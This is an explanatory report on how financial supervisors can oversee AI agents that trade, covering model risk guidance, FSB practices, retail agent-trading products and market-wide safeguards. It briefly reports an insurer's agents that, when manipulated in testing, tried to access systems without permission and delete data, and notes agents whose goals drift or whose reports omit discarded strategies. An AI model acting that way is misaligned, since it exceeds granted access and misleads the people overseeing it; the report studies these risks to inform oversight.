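# Can financial supervisors still understand markets in which AI agents trade and make contracts?

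## What AI agents do in finance and what supervisors need to know about them

Financial supervisors are public authorities that examine financial firms and markets and can require them to change. The main supervisors in Britain are the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the United States, several agencies share the job, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Supervisors cannot redo the work of the firms they examine. Supervision instead depends on independent people who can understand each important product, trading strategy or model well enough to object to it. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates for use in decisions.

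AI agents make that assumption less reliable. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as researching a share and then buying it, without approval of each step. Automated trading is not new, but conventional trading programs follow rules that people wrote. An agent can also write the rules, including a great many overnight.

Proposals for supervising AI agents in finance fall into roughly three groups. The first would extend the rules that banks already apply to model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The second would monitor agents at the level of the market and stop them when they cause trouble. The third, and most restrictive, would allow only what people can understand. To choose between them, it helps to know who has to understand what, and how much agents do in finance today.

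### Who has to understand, and in what sense

The builders of a trading system come first. They are the researchers and engineers who design it and, increasingly, an outside technology company that supplies its AI. The firm's independent reviewers come second. They carry out validation, which means checking that a model is soundly designed and performs as intended. Validators are usually people who did not build the model, and where the builders do some of the checking, independent people should review it. Regulators want these reviewers to provide "effective challenge", which is critical review by informed, independent people with the standing to force changes. The firm's supervisor comes third, working from outside the firm, examining a sample, and depending heavily on what the reviewers wrote down. The authority that watches the financial system as a whole comes last. In Britain this is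 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. It focuses more on what happens when many firms' systems act at once than on whether one firm's system is sound.

People who argue about whether this chain still works often mean different things by "understand". They may mean knowing what data a system uses, what it computes and why it produced one order and not another. They may mean being able to predict what the system will do under stress, when prices are falling fast and the data no longer resembles anything in its history. Or they may mean knowing whether a customer, a fund's investors, a bank's shareholders or the taxpayer bears the loss if the system fails.

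It is possible to have one of these without the others. Anyone can learn in a minute how a ten-line program works if all it does is sell a share whenever the price drops 5 per cent, but that knowledge is little help in predicting when a thousand traders will turn out to be running the same program. Conversely, FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, points out that a firm may be unable to say which factors drove a price forecast but can still check afterwards whether the forecast was right. The review concludes that there will be practical limits to explaining how complex models work inside, and that firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls.

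That seems fair for a forecast that is checked against outcomes every few minutes. It is much weaker for behaviour in a crisis, because there is very little to check against until the crisis comes.

### One agent, from instruction to trade

In a hypothetical case, a portfolio manager at a mid-sized London fund tells an agent to find a rule for trading the shares of medium-sized British companies in the days after they publish their results, and to apply it with up to £20 million. The agent runs on a language model that the fund rents from a technology company.

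Overnight, the agent reads ten years of company results, writes code for 400 candidate trading rules and backtests each one, checking what it would have earned at past prices. It keeps only one rule, which is to buy a company's shares if management's written statement is more positive than the last one and few analysts follow the company, and to sell them six days later. This rule is an AI-generated strategy because an AI system devised it, even if a person or an ordinary program carries it out.

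On Tuesday a pump-maker publishes its results. The agent scores the statement's tone as positive and sends an order to buy 30,000 shares, worth about £600,000. Before the order reaches the exchange, a layer of ordinary software checks the price against a permitted band, the size against a maximum, and the fund's total position against its limit. This layer is the part of the example closest to real practice. FMSB describes such gateway controls as standard and stresses that they sit outside the AI. The order passes these checks, the exchange matches it with a seller, and the fund owns the shares.

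The fund's engineers, who built the agent, have the fullest view. They can read the instruction, the code, the log of every step and any explanation the agent wrote for its choice, but they cannot see why the language model scored that statement as cheerful. The agent's explanation may not match the computation that produced the score, and the people who trained the model work for another company.

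An AI agent might test 400 trading rules and send a fund's reviewers a file containing the best one. The rule is two lines long and easy to read, and its backtest looks good. But the best of 400 worthless rules will also look good, so the reviewers can't judge the backtest without knowing about the 399 rules the agent discarded, which are easy to leave out of the file. If the agent proposes a replacement a week later, the reviewers have to start again.

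If this fund is in the year's sample, the supervisor may arrive months later. By then the evidence is an inventory of systems, a set of policies and the reviewers' file. The supervisor has the power to ask for everything the engineers have, but not the time to do so for every system. The supervisor can establish fairly quickly that the position limit caps the money at stake at £20 million and that the fund's investors would bear the loss.

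If the Financial Policy Committee's staff looked at the trade at all, they would see it as one among millions. But suppose eleven other funds rent the same language model, and all twelve agents read the pump-maker's statement the same way. Nobody inside any of the funds can know this. An authority with data from all twelve could notice twelve purchases in the same minute, but it could predict the twelve sales six days later only if it also knew that the agents share a supplier and follow similar rules.

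People further along the chain from the builder know less about how the agent works, but the builder cannot see the behaviour that matters most in a crisis. Breeden (2026) made much the same point in *Agents of change*, a speech on behalf of the Bank of England, when she said that the question for financial stability now extends from whether firms use models well to whether the system can "observe and contain" the behaviour that results.

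### Agents that already trade for the public

The agents with the freest hand at the end of 2026 are in an unexpected place, the brokerage accounts of private customers.

On 27 May the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to its platform. According to Robinhood (2026), the customer opens a dedicated account and connects an agent to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI programs to outside services. The agent can use only the money in that account. Robinhood's examples include an agent that finds concentrated risks in a portfolio and rebalances it, and one that backtests a strategy of buying oversold shares and then runs it. Agents show the customer a preview of an order only "when appropriate", but the customer is notified of every trade and can follow a live feed of activity and profits. The customer can also disconnect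 the agent with one tap, a simple form of kill switch, which is a mechanism that halts a system's trading or cuts off its access. Robinhood also offers a companion credit card that agents can use to make purchases.

According to the disclosures below the announcement, orders may go out without the customer's direct input on each one, and AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The one-tap button helps only a customer who is watching. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. If a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, but only after the trade has happened.

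In this case, the builder in the chain is an AI company plus a customer who typed some instructions. There are no independent reviewers. The SEC supervises the broker, and the broker disclaims any knowledge of how the agent works. The only clear part is that the customer bears the loss. In June, seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC to ask, among other things, whether the law should keep it that way.

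Robinhood's competitors launched similar products at about the same time, but mostly gave the agent less freedom. Miczulski compares them in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. Public, another American broker, began rolling out its Agents on 31 March. The customer must approve an agent before it goes live, and the agent operates entirely within Public's own environment. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, released a tool on 11 June that works within strict limits the user sets on trade size and spending. The company compares using it to handing over a gift card. SoFi's Composer, launched in late June, follows rules that the customer sets and can backtest first, so it is arguably closer to traditional automation than to an agent. Robinhood started with shares, but soon added options and then announced cryptocurrency.

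All four products are live and handle real money, though Robinhood labelled its own a beta at launch. A dedicated account or a spending limit caps what one customer can lose, but it does not address what many customers' agents might do together if most of them run on the same few models. The members of Congress also raised this concern.

### What banks and trading firms do

Professional firms are more cautious. FMSB sorts their uses of AI in trading by how close the AI comes to the market. Support tools are the furthest away. They draft research reports, review trade documents or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Modules that feed an estimate into a larger system are one step closer, and practitioners mention this use most often. In a typical case, an algorithm splits a big order across the day to trade near the average price. AI may forecast the day's prices and volumes,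 while conventional code splits the order and trades. In the systems closest to the market, AI output helps decide an action, such as which exchange to send an order to. Many of these systems predate the recent advances in AI.

The review found no trading system running with full autonomy. To its members' knowledge, nobody was using generative AI (the kind that writes text and code) in direct trading. The review uses an illustrative case of two bond dealers, whose learning agents set prices and react to each other, to show which controls such agents would need.

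Supervisors have reasons to be cautious about relying on this review. It came out in February 2026 and draws on conversations with the industry body's own members, who have an interest in the conclusion that existing controls are mostly adequate. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but she cited this same review as evidence, so her statement is not independent confirmation.

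Better evidence came in October from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 80 per cent of those had deployed AI agents. The same share used agents to support human decisions, while 46 per cent had agents that could act within predefined rules and 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy", where a person must approve certain actions. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. The most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9 per cent of firms used, or expected to use within a year, agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve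 outcomes for customers.

These are firms' own answers, from a sample that does not cover the whole industry, and the word "agent" has no fixed meaning. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that without a clear definition of agentic AI, claims of adoption should be treated with caution. A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found 52 per cent of firms "experimenting" with agentic AI, according to Retail Banker International, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a deep gap between early experiments and use across a whole institution. Much of what firms count as agent adoption is therefore still experimental. The finding about trades is more reliable, because there is little ambiguity about whether software buys and sells on a firm's behalf.

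Among the largest institutions, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report from November.

The survey results that are most awkward for supervision concern outside suppliers. These suppliers provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Yet 凤凰网 reports that only 24 per cent of firms told the regulators they understood such third-party systems in depth, and that 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems. This is a problem even where no AI agents trade, because supervisors rely most on the independent reviewer, who at many firms is already passing on a supplier's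 account of how the system works.

Supervisors also need to catch up on AI. Of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey, 48 per cent were still exploring its use or had not engaged with it. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, the survey recommends that supervisors adopt agents that can monitor and test at machine speed, though supervisors would then have to understand those agents as well as the ones trading in the market.

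### Funds that let AI propose the strategy

Some AI agents devise trading signals, a use between research and trading that counts of trading agents miss. In July 2025 Man Group, the world's largest listed hedge fund company, disclosed that its quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, had begun to use a system known internally as AlphaGPT (Bloomberg Law, *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals*, 2025). AlphaGPT looks through data for ideas, writes the code for a possible trading signal and tests it on historical prices.

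Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Group, said in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* that the system finishes all three steps before any person sees the result, and can produce a workable research idea in minutes where people take days. The idea then goes through the same research review and investment committee as a human researcher's. Gary Collier, the chief technology officer, said in WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* that agents had independently produced profitable ideas and that human committees still vet them. In June 2026 his colleague Antoine Forterre told a derivatives conference that the firm had trained agents to work alongside its human quantitative researchers, searching 40 years of data for predictors of investment performance (FIA, 2026).

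Man Group already uses agentic AI to find trading signals. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports that several dozen AlphaGPT signals have been approved for live trading. To judge that figure, a reviewer would want to know how many signals AlphaGPT proposed.

This is consistent with FMSB's finding that generative AI stays out of direct trading, because once the committee approves a signal, it can run as ordinary code without a language model. But it changes the research stage. When a human researcher brings an idea to the committee, its members can ask why she thought of it, what else she tried and what would make her drop it. AlphaGPT gives them a finished package, and if they put the same questions to the system, they have to check its answers too. Some of the relevant knowledge may also be held outside the firm. Hedgeweek's *Man Group partners with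 Anthropic to embed AI across investment processes* reports that the Man Group has a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to build AI into its investment processes.

Citadel and Bridgewater, two other large funds, are also expanding their use of AI in research and operations but warn against relying on it too much, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

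### What is still only a forecast

Agents that choose and execute trades on their own for large institutions are still a forecast, and so are markets in which such agents deal mostly with one another. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be still limited. The committee warned that wider use could lead to faster flows of deposits and sharper swings in markets.

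Human traders do not expect agentic traders soon. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they see two obstacles, the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of relationships between people. The traders have an interest in protecting their jobs, but their reasons are sensible, and the large banks' refusal to let AI decide trades suggests that their employers share at least the concern about rogue agents.

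But both obstacles are reasons for a firm to withhold permission, not limits on what the technology can do, and a firm can grant permission quickly. Breeden noted that the length of software task that the best AI models can complete had been doubling about every seven months and then about every four, and she warned that trading firms' caution "could change quickly". Retail brokers have already become less cautious, and by Miczulski's count, agentic trading took about four months to go from a novelty to something that several major platforms offer.

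## The case for extending today's model risk rules

Retail brokers made agentic trading an ordinary product in less time than a regulator would need to consult on a draft rulebook for AI agents. Partly for this reason, many supervisors and much of the industry would rather extend the model risk rules that banks already follow. Those rules go back fifteen years and cover what a bank should know about a model and who should check it. They depend little on the technology the model uses.

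Breeden and Woods (2026) made the British case for extending model risk rules in a letter to three government ministers on 1 April. Sarah Breeden is a deputy governor of the Bank of England, and Sam Woods heads the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The ministers had asked for a plan to enable safe AI innovation. Breeden and Woods replied that the PRA's 2023 principles for model risk are "technology-agnostic", though the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. They said they would build on those principles, using what the PRA has learned about good practice, and did not propose separate rules for AI.

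The FCA has taken a similar approach. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision, talks with industry and the FCA's AI testing schemes for firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reports an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the FCA publication is meant to help firms apply the existing regulatory framework to AI.

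The industry agrees. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents banks and securities firms through trade bodies in Europe, Asia and the United States. In July it asked international standard-setters to make clear that firms can use their existing frameworks wherever these already achieve the intended result, because it wants to avoid separate committees and paperwork for AI (GFMA, 2026).

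### What happens to a model inside a bank

Today's model risk rules come from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The American agencies have since replaced it, but large banks built their model risk departments around it, and later rules in Britain and elsewhere keep most of its parts. To see how it would apply to an agent, suppose the agent in the pump-maker example works for a bank instead of a fund.

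The bank starts by entering the model in an inventory, which records the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, who is responsible for it and when it was last validated. With an agent, it isn't obvious whether to list the language model the bank rents, the agent that runs on it, or the trading rule the agent wrote. If the bank lists only the rule, nobody reading the inventory will notice that the same agent wrote forty other rules.

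The bank then ranks its models by importance, so that reviewers spend their time where a mistake would do the most damage. The PRA expects the ranking to reflect both how much depends on a model and how complex it is. A model that sets the capital for an entire mortgage book ranks at the top. A share-trading rule with a limit of £20 million probably ranks near the bottom and gets a light review. That is sensible for one rule, but fifty such rules can put £1 billion at stake. SR 11-7 addressed this problem, at least within one bank, with guidance to consider model risk in aggregate, including the chance that models with the same data, assumptions or methods will go wrong together. A bank that took this seriously would add up everything that depends on one language model and rank the total.

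Next, reviewers examine the design. They ask why a cheerful statement from management should predict a higher share price, why the effect should last six days, and why it should be stronger in companies that few analysts follow. They also vary the assumptions. If the profit disappears when the holding period goes from six days to seven, the theory behind the rule is probably wrong, even if the agent has explained it well.

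Reviewers next compare the model's predictions with outcomes, which they can do without seeing inside the model. Suppose a model estimates that a trading desk will lose more than £5 million on one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. If the desk has ten such days in a year, the model is almost certainly wrong. If the model were correct and bad days were independent of one another, a year with that many would occur less than once in a thousand years. The arithmetic is the same for a one-line formula and a neural network. Validators call this backtesting, but they want results from a period that the model's builders did not use, whereas the agent in the earlier example replays rules on old prices that it has already searched.

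Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data still arrives correctly, compare the results with those of another model, and count how often people override them. Frequent overrides are a sign that the people who work with the model don't trust it. A change in the market or in the model should trigger a fresh review. An agent therefore has to be reviewed whenever its supplier updates the language model, and the bank may not control when that happens.

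All this work is of little use if nobody can object to the results. The agencies therefore made effective challenge the guiding principle of their 2011 guidance, and said that it depends on competence, incentives and influence. Competence means enough technical knowledge to find the flaw. Incentives are better when reviewers are separate from the builders and when their pay and the firm's culture reward them for finding fault. Influence is the power to get something changed, and it comes from formal authority, standing in the firm and the support of senior managers. A bank can easily have competence and good incentives without influence. For example, the head of trading can ignore an excellent memo from a first-rate mathematician who has no stake in the trading desk.

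None of the three conditions mentions a technology, so people who favour extending the rules think they will also work for AI. There is at least one example of the process working on AI in trading, in a June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, called *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large international bank had built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the simpler model in use. In tests it did not do so consistently, and its training data did not represent the data it would handle in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one, and its reviewers did not need a rule about neural networks to do this. The FSB does not name the bank, and it chose its cases to illustrate good practice, so the example does not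 show how often this happens.

### What counts as a model in Washington and London

Whether the machinery applies to an agent depends first on whether the agent is a "model", and the rulebooks disagree.

Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data or judgements into numerical estimates. The guidance was not law, but examiners criticised banks that fell short of it.

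On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced it with guidance known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, limits the term "model" to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, and banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism.

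The PRA's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model is close to the American one of 2011 but also allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that labels a company's statement "more positive than last year". SS1/23 is not binding, but the PRA expects banks to assess themselves against it, fix the gaps and make a named senior manager responsible.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to 2026) | SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, since May 2024) |
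|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and from 2017 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and large investment firms that may use their own models to calculate capital |
| What a model is | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same idea, but only if the method is complex | A quantitative method whose output may be quantitative or qualitative |
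| AI agents | No mention | Outside the scope | No exclusion, so an agent can qualify |
| Force | Guidance, but examiners criticised shortfalls | No criticism for non-compliance | Supervisory expectation, with a responsible senior manager |

These differences can leave a bank with guidance on reviewing a rule but none on reviewing the agent that wrote it. Suppose a large American bank's committee approves the pump-maker rule, which then runs as ordinary code. The rule is probably still a model under SR 26-2, because it rests on a statistical theory about tone and prices, but the agent is not. Yet the agent's records contain the most useful evidence about the rule, which is the 399 candidates the agent discarded. A careful reviewer can still ask for them, since the guidance also covers how banks develop models, but a reviewer who looks only at what is in scope may not think to do so.

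The larger gap is that all three apply only to banks and a few similar firms. SS1/23 does not cover the mid-sized London fund in the original example, or a hedge fund that lets an AI system look for trading signals. Robinhood's brokerage is not a bank. Extending today's model risk rules therefore means applying them both to agents and to firms that have never had to follow such rules.

Other countries have gone further. Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, includes AI methods in its definition of a model and applies to insurers as well as banks. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed separate guidelines on AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. But the steps they call for are much like those in the 2011 US guidance on model risk, such as keeping an inventory, assessing each system's importance and applying controls throughout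 its life.

### Why the old machinery might be enough

The best argument for extending the rules is that banks have long used opaque models, bought from outside companies that would not show them the code. SR 11-7 still called for banks to validate these products, but acknowledged that they might have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond, and on comparing the results with another model's. A bank that rents a language model is in a similar position, though the product is much larger and less predictable.

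Rules that apply only to AI also have to define AI, and people will argue about the definition. GFMA cites the European Central Bank's request in March 2026 to leave the simplest statistical models, such as linear and logistic regression, out of the European Union's definition of high-risk AI systems, on the grounds that they are inherently easy to interpret. That seems right, but nobody has to settle the question under a rule that covers every important model, and firms have no reason to describe their systems as something other than AI.

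GFMA also argues, convincingly, that rigid expectations about a particular technology would soon be obsolete. A rule requiring that someone independent be able to find a system's flaws and force a change will stay relevant longer than a list of approved techniques.

Extending the existing rules also keeps it clear who is responsible for mistakes. A bank already has a credit risk manager, a validation team and a director who are responsible for loan limits, including when an agent sets them. With a parallel AI committee, each of them could blame the committee if the agent went wrong.

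Firms' apparent satisfaction with the present rules is limited evidence that the rules are adequate, because regulated firms seldom ask for more regulation. According to Breeden and Woods, many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper saw no regulatory barriers to the safe adoption of AI, but a lack of barriers doesn't show that the safeguards are good. In three meetings with banks and insurers late in 2025, most participants did not yet see a need for detailed rules or guidance on AI. However, the same meetings brought out a need for risk management to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI, which is more telling. Breeden and Woods say they are keeping their approach under review, including whether AI needs further guardrails.

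The FSB describes a fraud system that provides better evidence. A large international bank uses an agent to watch for new scams and propose rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. The process is very similar to a fund's when an AI system proposes a trading signal and a committee approves it. It shows that people can stay in charge of rules even when an agent writes many of them.

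Fraud rules are easier to check than trading rules, though. Customers complain about payments they did not make, so the bank soon finds out whether a rule caught the right ones. A trading rule can make or lose money for months through luck, so its early results may not show whether it is any good.

GFMA concedes that parts of the existing rules do not carry over to AI. Most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers, which do not give access to their training data, testing methods or validation data, so a reviewer who has to check the quality of the training data can't. GFMA adds that approval before launch is not enough for a system whose abilities may change afterwards, and it wants more attention paid to monitoring agents as they run. These concessions carry some weight, because GFMA's members would find it convenient if the old rules worked. They still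 leave a case for keeping the framework, but much of the work done under it has to change.

### What the FSB would have firms do

The FSB's practices are the most detailed attempt so far to describe that work. They apply to all types of financial institution, whereas model risk rules cover mainly banks, but they are voluntary and so may not close that gap in practice. The draft of 10 June 2026 contains twelve practices, four on running the organisation and eight on managing AI from the first idea through to daily use. The two that matter most here concern explainability and human oversight.

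The FSB uses "explainability" to mean the extent to which people can understand how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. A global explanation covers how the system behaves in general, which for an agent means the steps it typically takes and the choices it commonly makes. A local explanation traces a single result. For the pump-maker trade, it would show that the agent read the statement, scored it as positive, checked how many analysts follow the company and sent the order, but not why the language model gave that score.

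The FSB accepts this limit. It recommends logging what an agent did, including the intermediate steps, and notes that these logs can improve staff's understanding "short of full explainability". GFMA asks whether regulators should count such records as explainability. The answer matters because almost any agent can pass if a log is enough, but very few agents built on language models will pass if the score itself needs an explanation.

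The advice on what to do about an opaque system runs roughly as follows. When a more explainable system performs about as well, the firm may choose it at the design stage. Otherwise it can apply methods that estimate, after the event, which inputs drove an output. The FSB warns against relying on any one of these methods, because they have assumptions of their own and some depend on yet another model. Where the system is still hard to explain, the firm adds compensating controls, which are safeguards that limit the damage from what nobody understands. They include:

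- tighter limits on what the system may do
- a rival model to compare it with
- tests with extreme inputs
- stricter control of data
- more extensive validation
- closer human scrutiny of what the system produces

If the controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm is willing to accept, the FSB says the firm should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior". This is surprisingly strict for a menu of voluntary practices. A bank that follows it might give up profit because its staff cannot understand how the system would earn it.

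But the advice gives firms a lot of latitude, because they only have to "consider" the alternative and they judge the remaining risk against their own risk appetite. A bank willing to take more risk can keep a more opaque system. GFMA would give firms slightly more latitude. It asked the FSB not to let its references to explainability become a general constraint on less explainable models where performance justifies them and suitable controls are in place.

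The FSB also describes different levels of human oversight. At the highest level, a person approves every decision, which suits health insurance claims better than share orders that have to go out in a fraction of a second. With less involvement, a person steps in only when something looks wrong, such as a result in which the system has low confidence. For very autonomous systems, people may only decide how much freedom the agent gets and set its boundaries. AI tools can do some of the monitoring and alert staff. The FSB also includes a kill switch and a way for customers to appeal against decisions.

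For agents in particular, it suggests giving each one its own identifier, restricting which data and tools it can access, and requiring one or two people to approve payments above a certain size. It also suggests testing how agents behave with one another, before and after launch. If staff approve everything an agent recommends without changes, the firm should investigate whether they are really reviewing the recommendations. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight as a common misconception about AI.

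The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that it is still voluntary and has twelve practices, with revisions on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight where the risk is higher, and for clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The draft had already mentioned approval at suitable checkpoints, and the final version makes that idea firmer.

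The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", a phrase GFMA had objected to. The new text says that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, but it removes a comforting analogy. A manager can guess fairly well what a junior trader will misunderstand, but has much less basis for guessing what an agent will misunderstand.

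Under the explainability practice, firms should still favour explainable systems where appropriate and add controls where transparency is limited. Neither DIGIT nor Reuters reports whether the advice to accept inferior performance was kept. DIGIT describes one of the report's cases, in which a large life insurer found during testing that it could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before launch, but only because it had thought to try the manipulation.

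### Agents outside the guidance

The obvious objection to extending the rules is that agencies in the United States, which has the largest financial markets, have just chosen to leave AI agents out of SR 26-2.

The agencies' stated reason for waiting is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". GFMA starts from the same observation but concludes that guidance should be neutral about technology, so that it survives the next change. Waiting has some merit. SR 26-2 is about methods that produce estimates, whereas an agent takes actions, and a bank that ran the wrong tests on an agent might trust it more than a bank that ran no tests. GFMA itself describes many practices for governing agents as immature.

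But while the agencies wait, a large American bank has official guidance on checking a formula that forecasts its deposits and none on checking an agent that moves them. Excluding agents also makes the technology-neutral position harder to defend, since guidance that excludes a technology by name is not neutral. Even if the agencies extended the guidance to agents, it would have little force, because a bank could disregard it without being criticised.

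The law still applies to agents. American banks have a general duty to operate safely and soundly, and examiners can object to an agent that endangers the bank whether or not it counts as a model. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders against credit and size limits before sending them, and to control those checks themselves. The rule applies no matter who or what wrote the order. The SEC also requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade.

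These duties leave most of the hard questions open. A duty to "operate safely" does not tell a reviewer what to test, and model risk guidance was meant to supply that detail. The duty about recommendations may not help a Robinhood customer, because Robinhood says it does not recommend or supervise customers' agents.

This was the main concern of the letter that Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and five other Democratic members of Congress sent to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June 2026. They asked thirteen questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required basic safeguards, such as limits on positions and order sizes, transaction logs and a process for disputes, and whether it needs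 new powers from Congress. They pointed out that AI developers have so far worked largely outside securities regulation, even though their systems make or enable investment decisions for the public. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025.

The members wanted written answers by 31 July, but it is unclear whether the SEC has replied. The banking agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. It is also unclear whether they have done so. The request alone would change little, because it would only gather opinions and the agencies would still have to write the guidance. An answer from the SEC could matter sooner, particularly on whether brokers keep their full duties when the customer supplies the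 AI agent.

Supporters of extending the rules can fairly reply that, for banks, the gap in scope is easy to close. The agencies could delete one sentence from SR 26-2, and the British rules have no such sentence. Extending the rules to retail trading is harder, because they need a validator who can object to a model, and a customer's agent has none. A regulator would first have to decide who should fill that role.

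### What reviewers and tests would have to deliver

Even if regulators closed the gap, the rules would still depend on competent reviewers, and that is the condition most in doubt. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only about a quarter of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth. Better training would help, but even a skilled reviewer can't assess information that a supplier withholds. GFMA wants suppliers to provide standard documents on their models' limitations and data, and to tell customers promptly about important changes. It also says that financial firms may lack the bargaining power to get these terms into contracts. Extending the rules therefore assumes either that suppliers will disclose more or that testing their models from the outside is enough.

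It also assumes that there will be enough reviewers, but firms themselves doubt that validation can grow as fast as the number of agents. To save effort, GFMA proposes letting business units test their own low-risk systems without the independent risk team. That is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings, but for small trading agents it would remove the separation between builders and reviewers that SR 11-7 relied on for good incentives. The ranking by importance would treat many such agents as low-risk because each handles little money.

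To be informative, the tests must also distinguish a sound strategy from one that was just the luckiest of several hundred, and their results must stay true after the agent starts work. The FSB describes assessing agents' performance as an area of active research, since a tester has to judge the steps an agent took as well as whether it reached its goal. A bank can expect an ordinary credit model it validates in March to be the same in June, but by then an agent may run on a new language model, with new tools and three months of notes from its own trading. The bank therefore has to either repeat the tests each time something important changes or rely on monitoring to check much of what validation used to check.

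Even excellent reviewers look at one firm at a time. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that practices for individual firms are "necessary but not sufficient", because some risks appear only when many firms act together. For example, the twelve funds that bought the pump-maker's shares in the same minute could all have validated their agents perfectly. GFMA nearly agrees on one point, since it wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI suppliers as a problem for the whole system and not for each firm to solve.

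## The case for watching and stopping agents at the level of the market

Some officials and economists conclude from cases like the twelve funds that authorities should focus less on understanding each agent and more on what agents do together.

Markets already treat human traders in much this way. Exchanges cap the size of orders, keep records of them and halt trading when prices move too far, without anyone testing a trader's reasoning before every order. These measures work on an agent even if nobody knows why it rated a company's statement as positive, and capping order sizes is hardly more trouble for ten thousand agents than for ten.

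Breeden gave the main official version of this argument in her June speech. She worried that agents might respond alike to the same triggers, making stressed markets more volatile, especially if the agents' objectives had drifted from what their owners intended. She also said that having a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails similar to kill switches or circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading after a large price move. But she presented these as ideas for research, and she still supports the Bank's model risk rules because she sees watching the market as an addition to checking firms.

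Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada go further in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025). They start with what a bank does on the one day in a thousand when its survival is in doubt. It can stay, by holding its risky assets or buying more from people who panic, or it can run, by selling its risky assets and withdrawing its lending. The first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may fail, so a bank that expects the others to run wants to go first.

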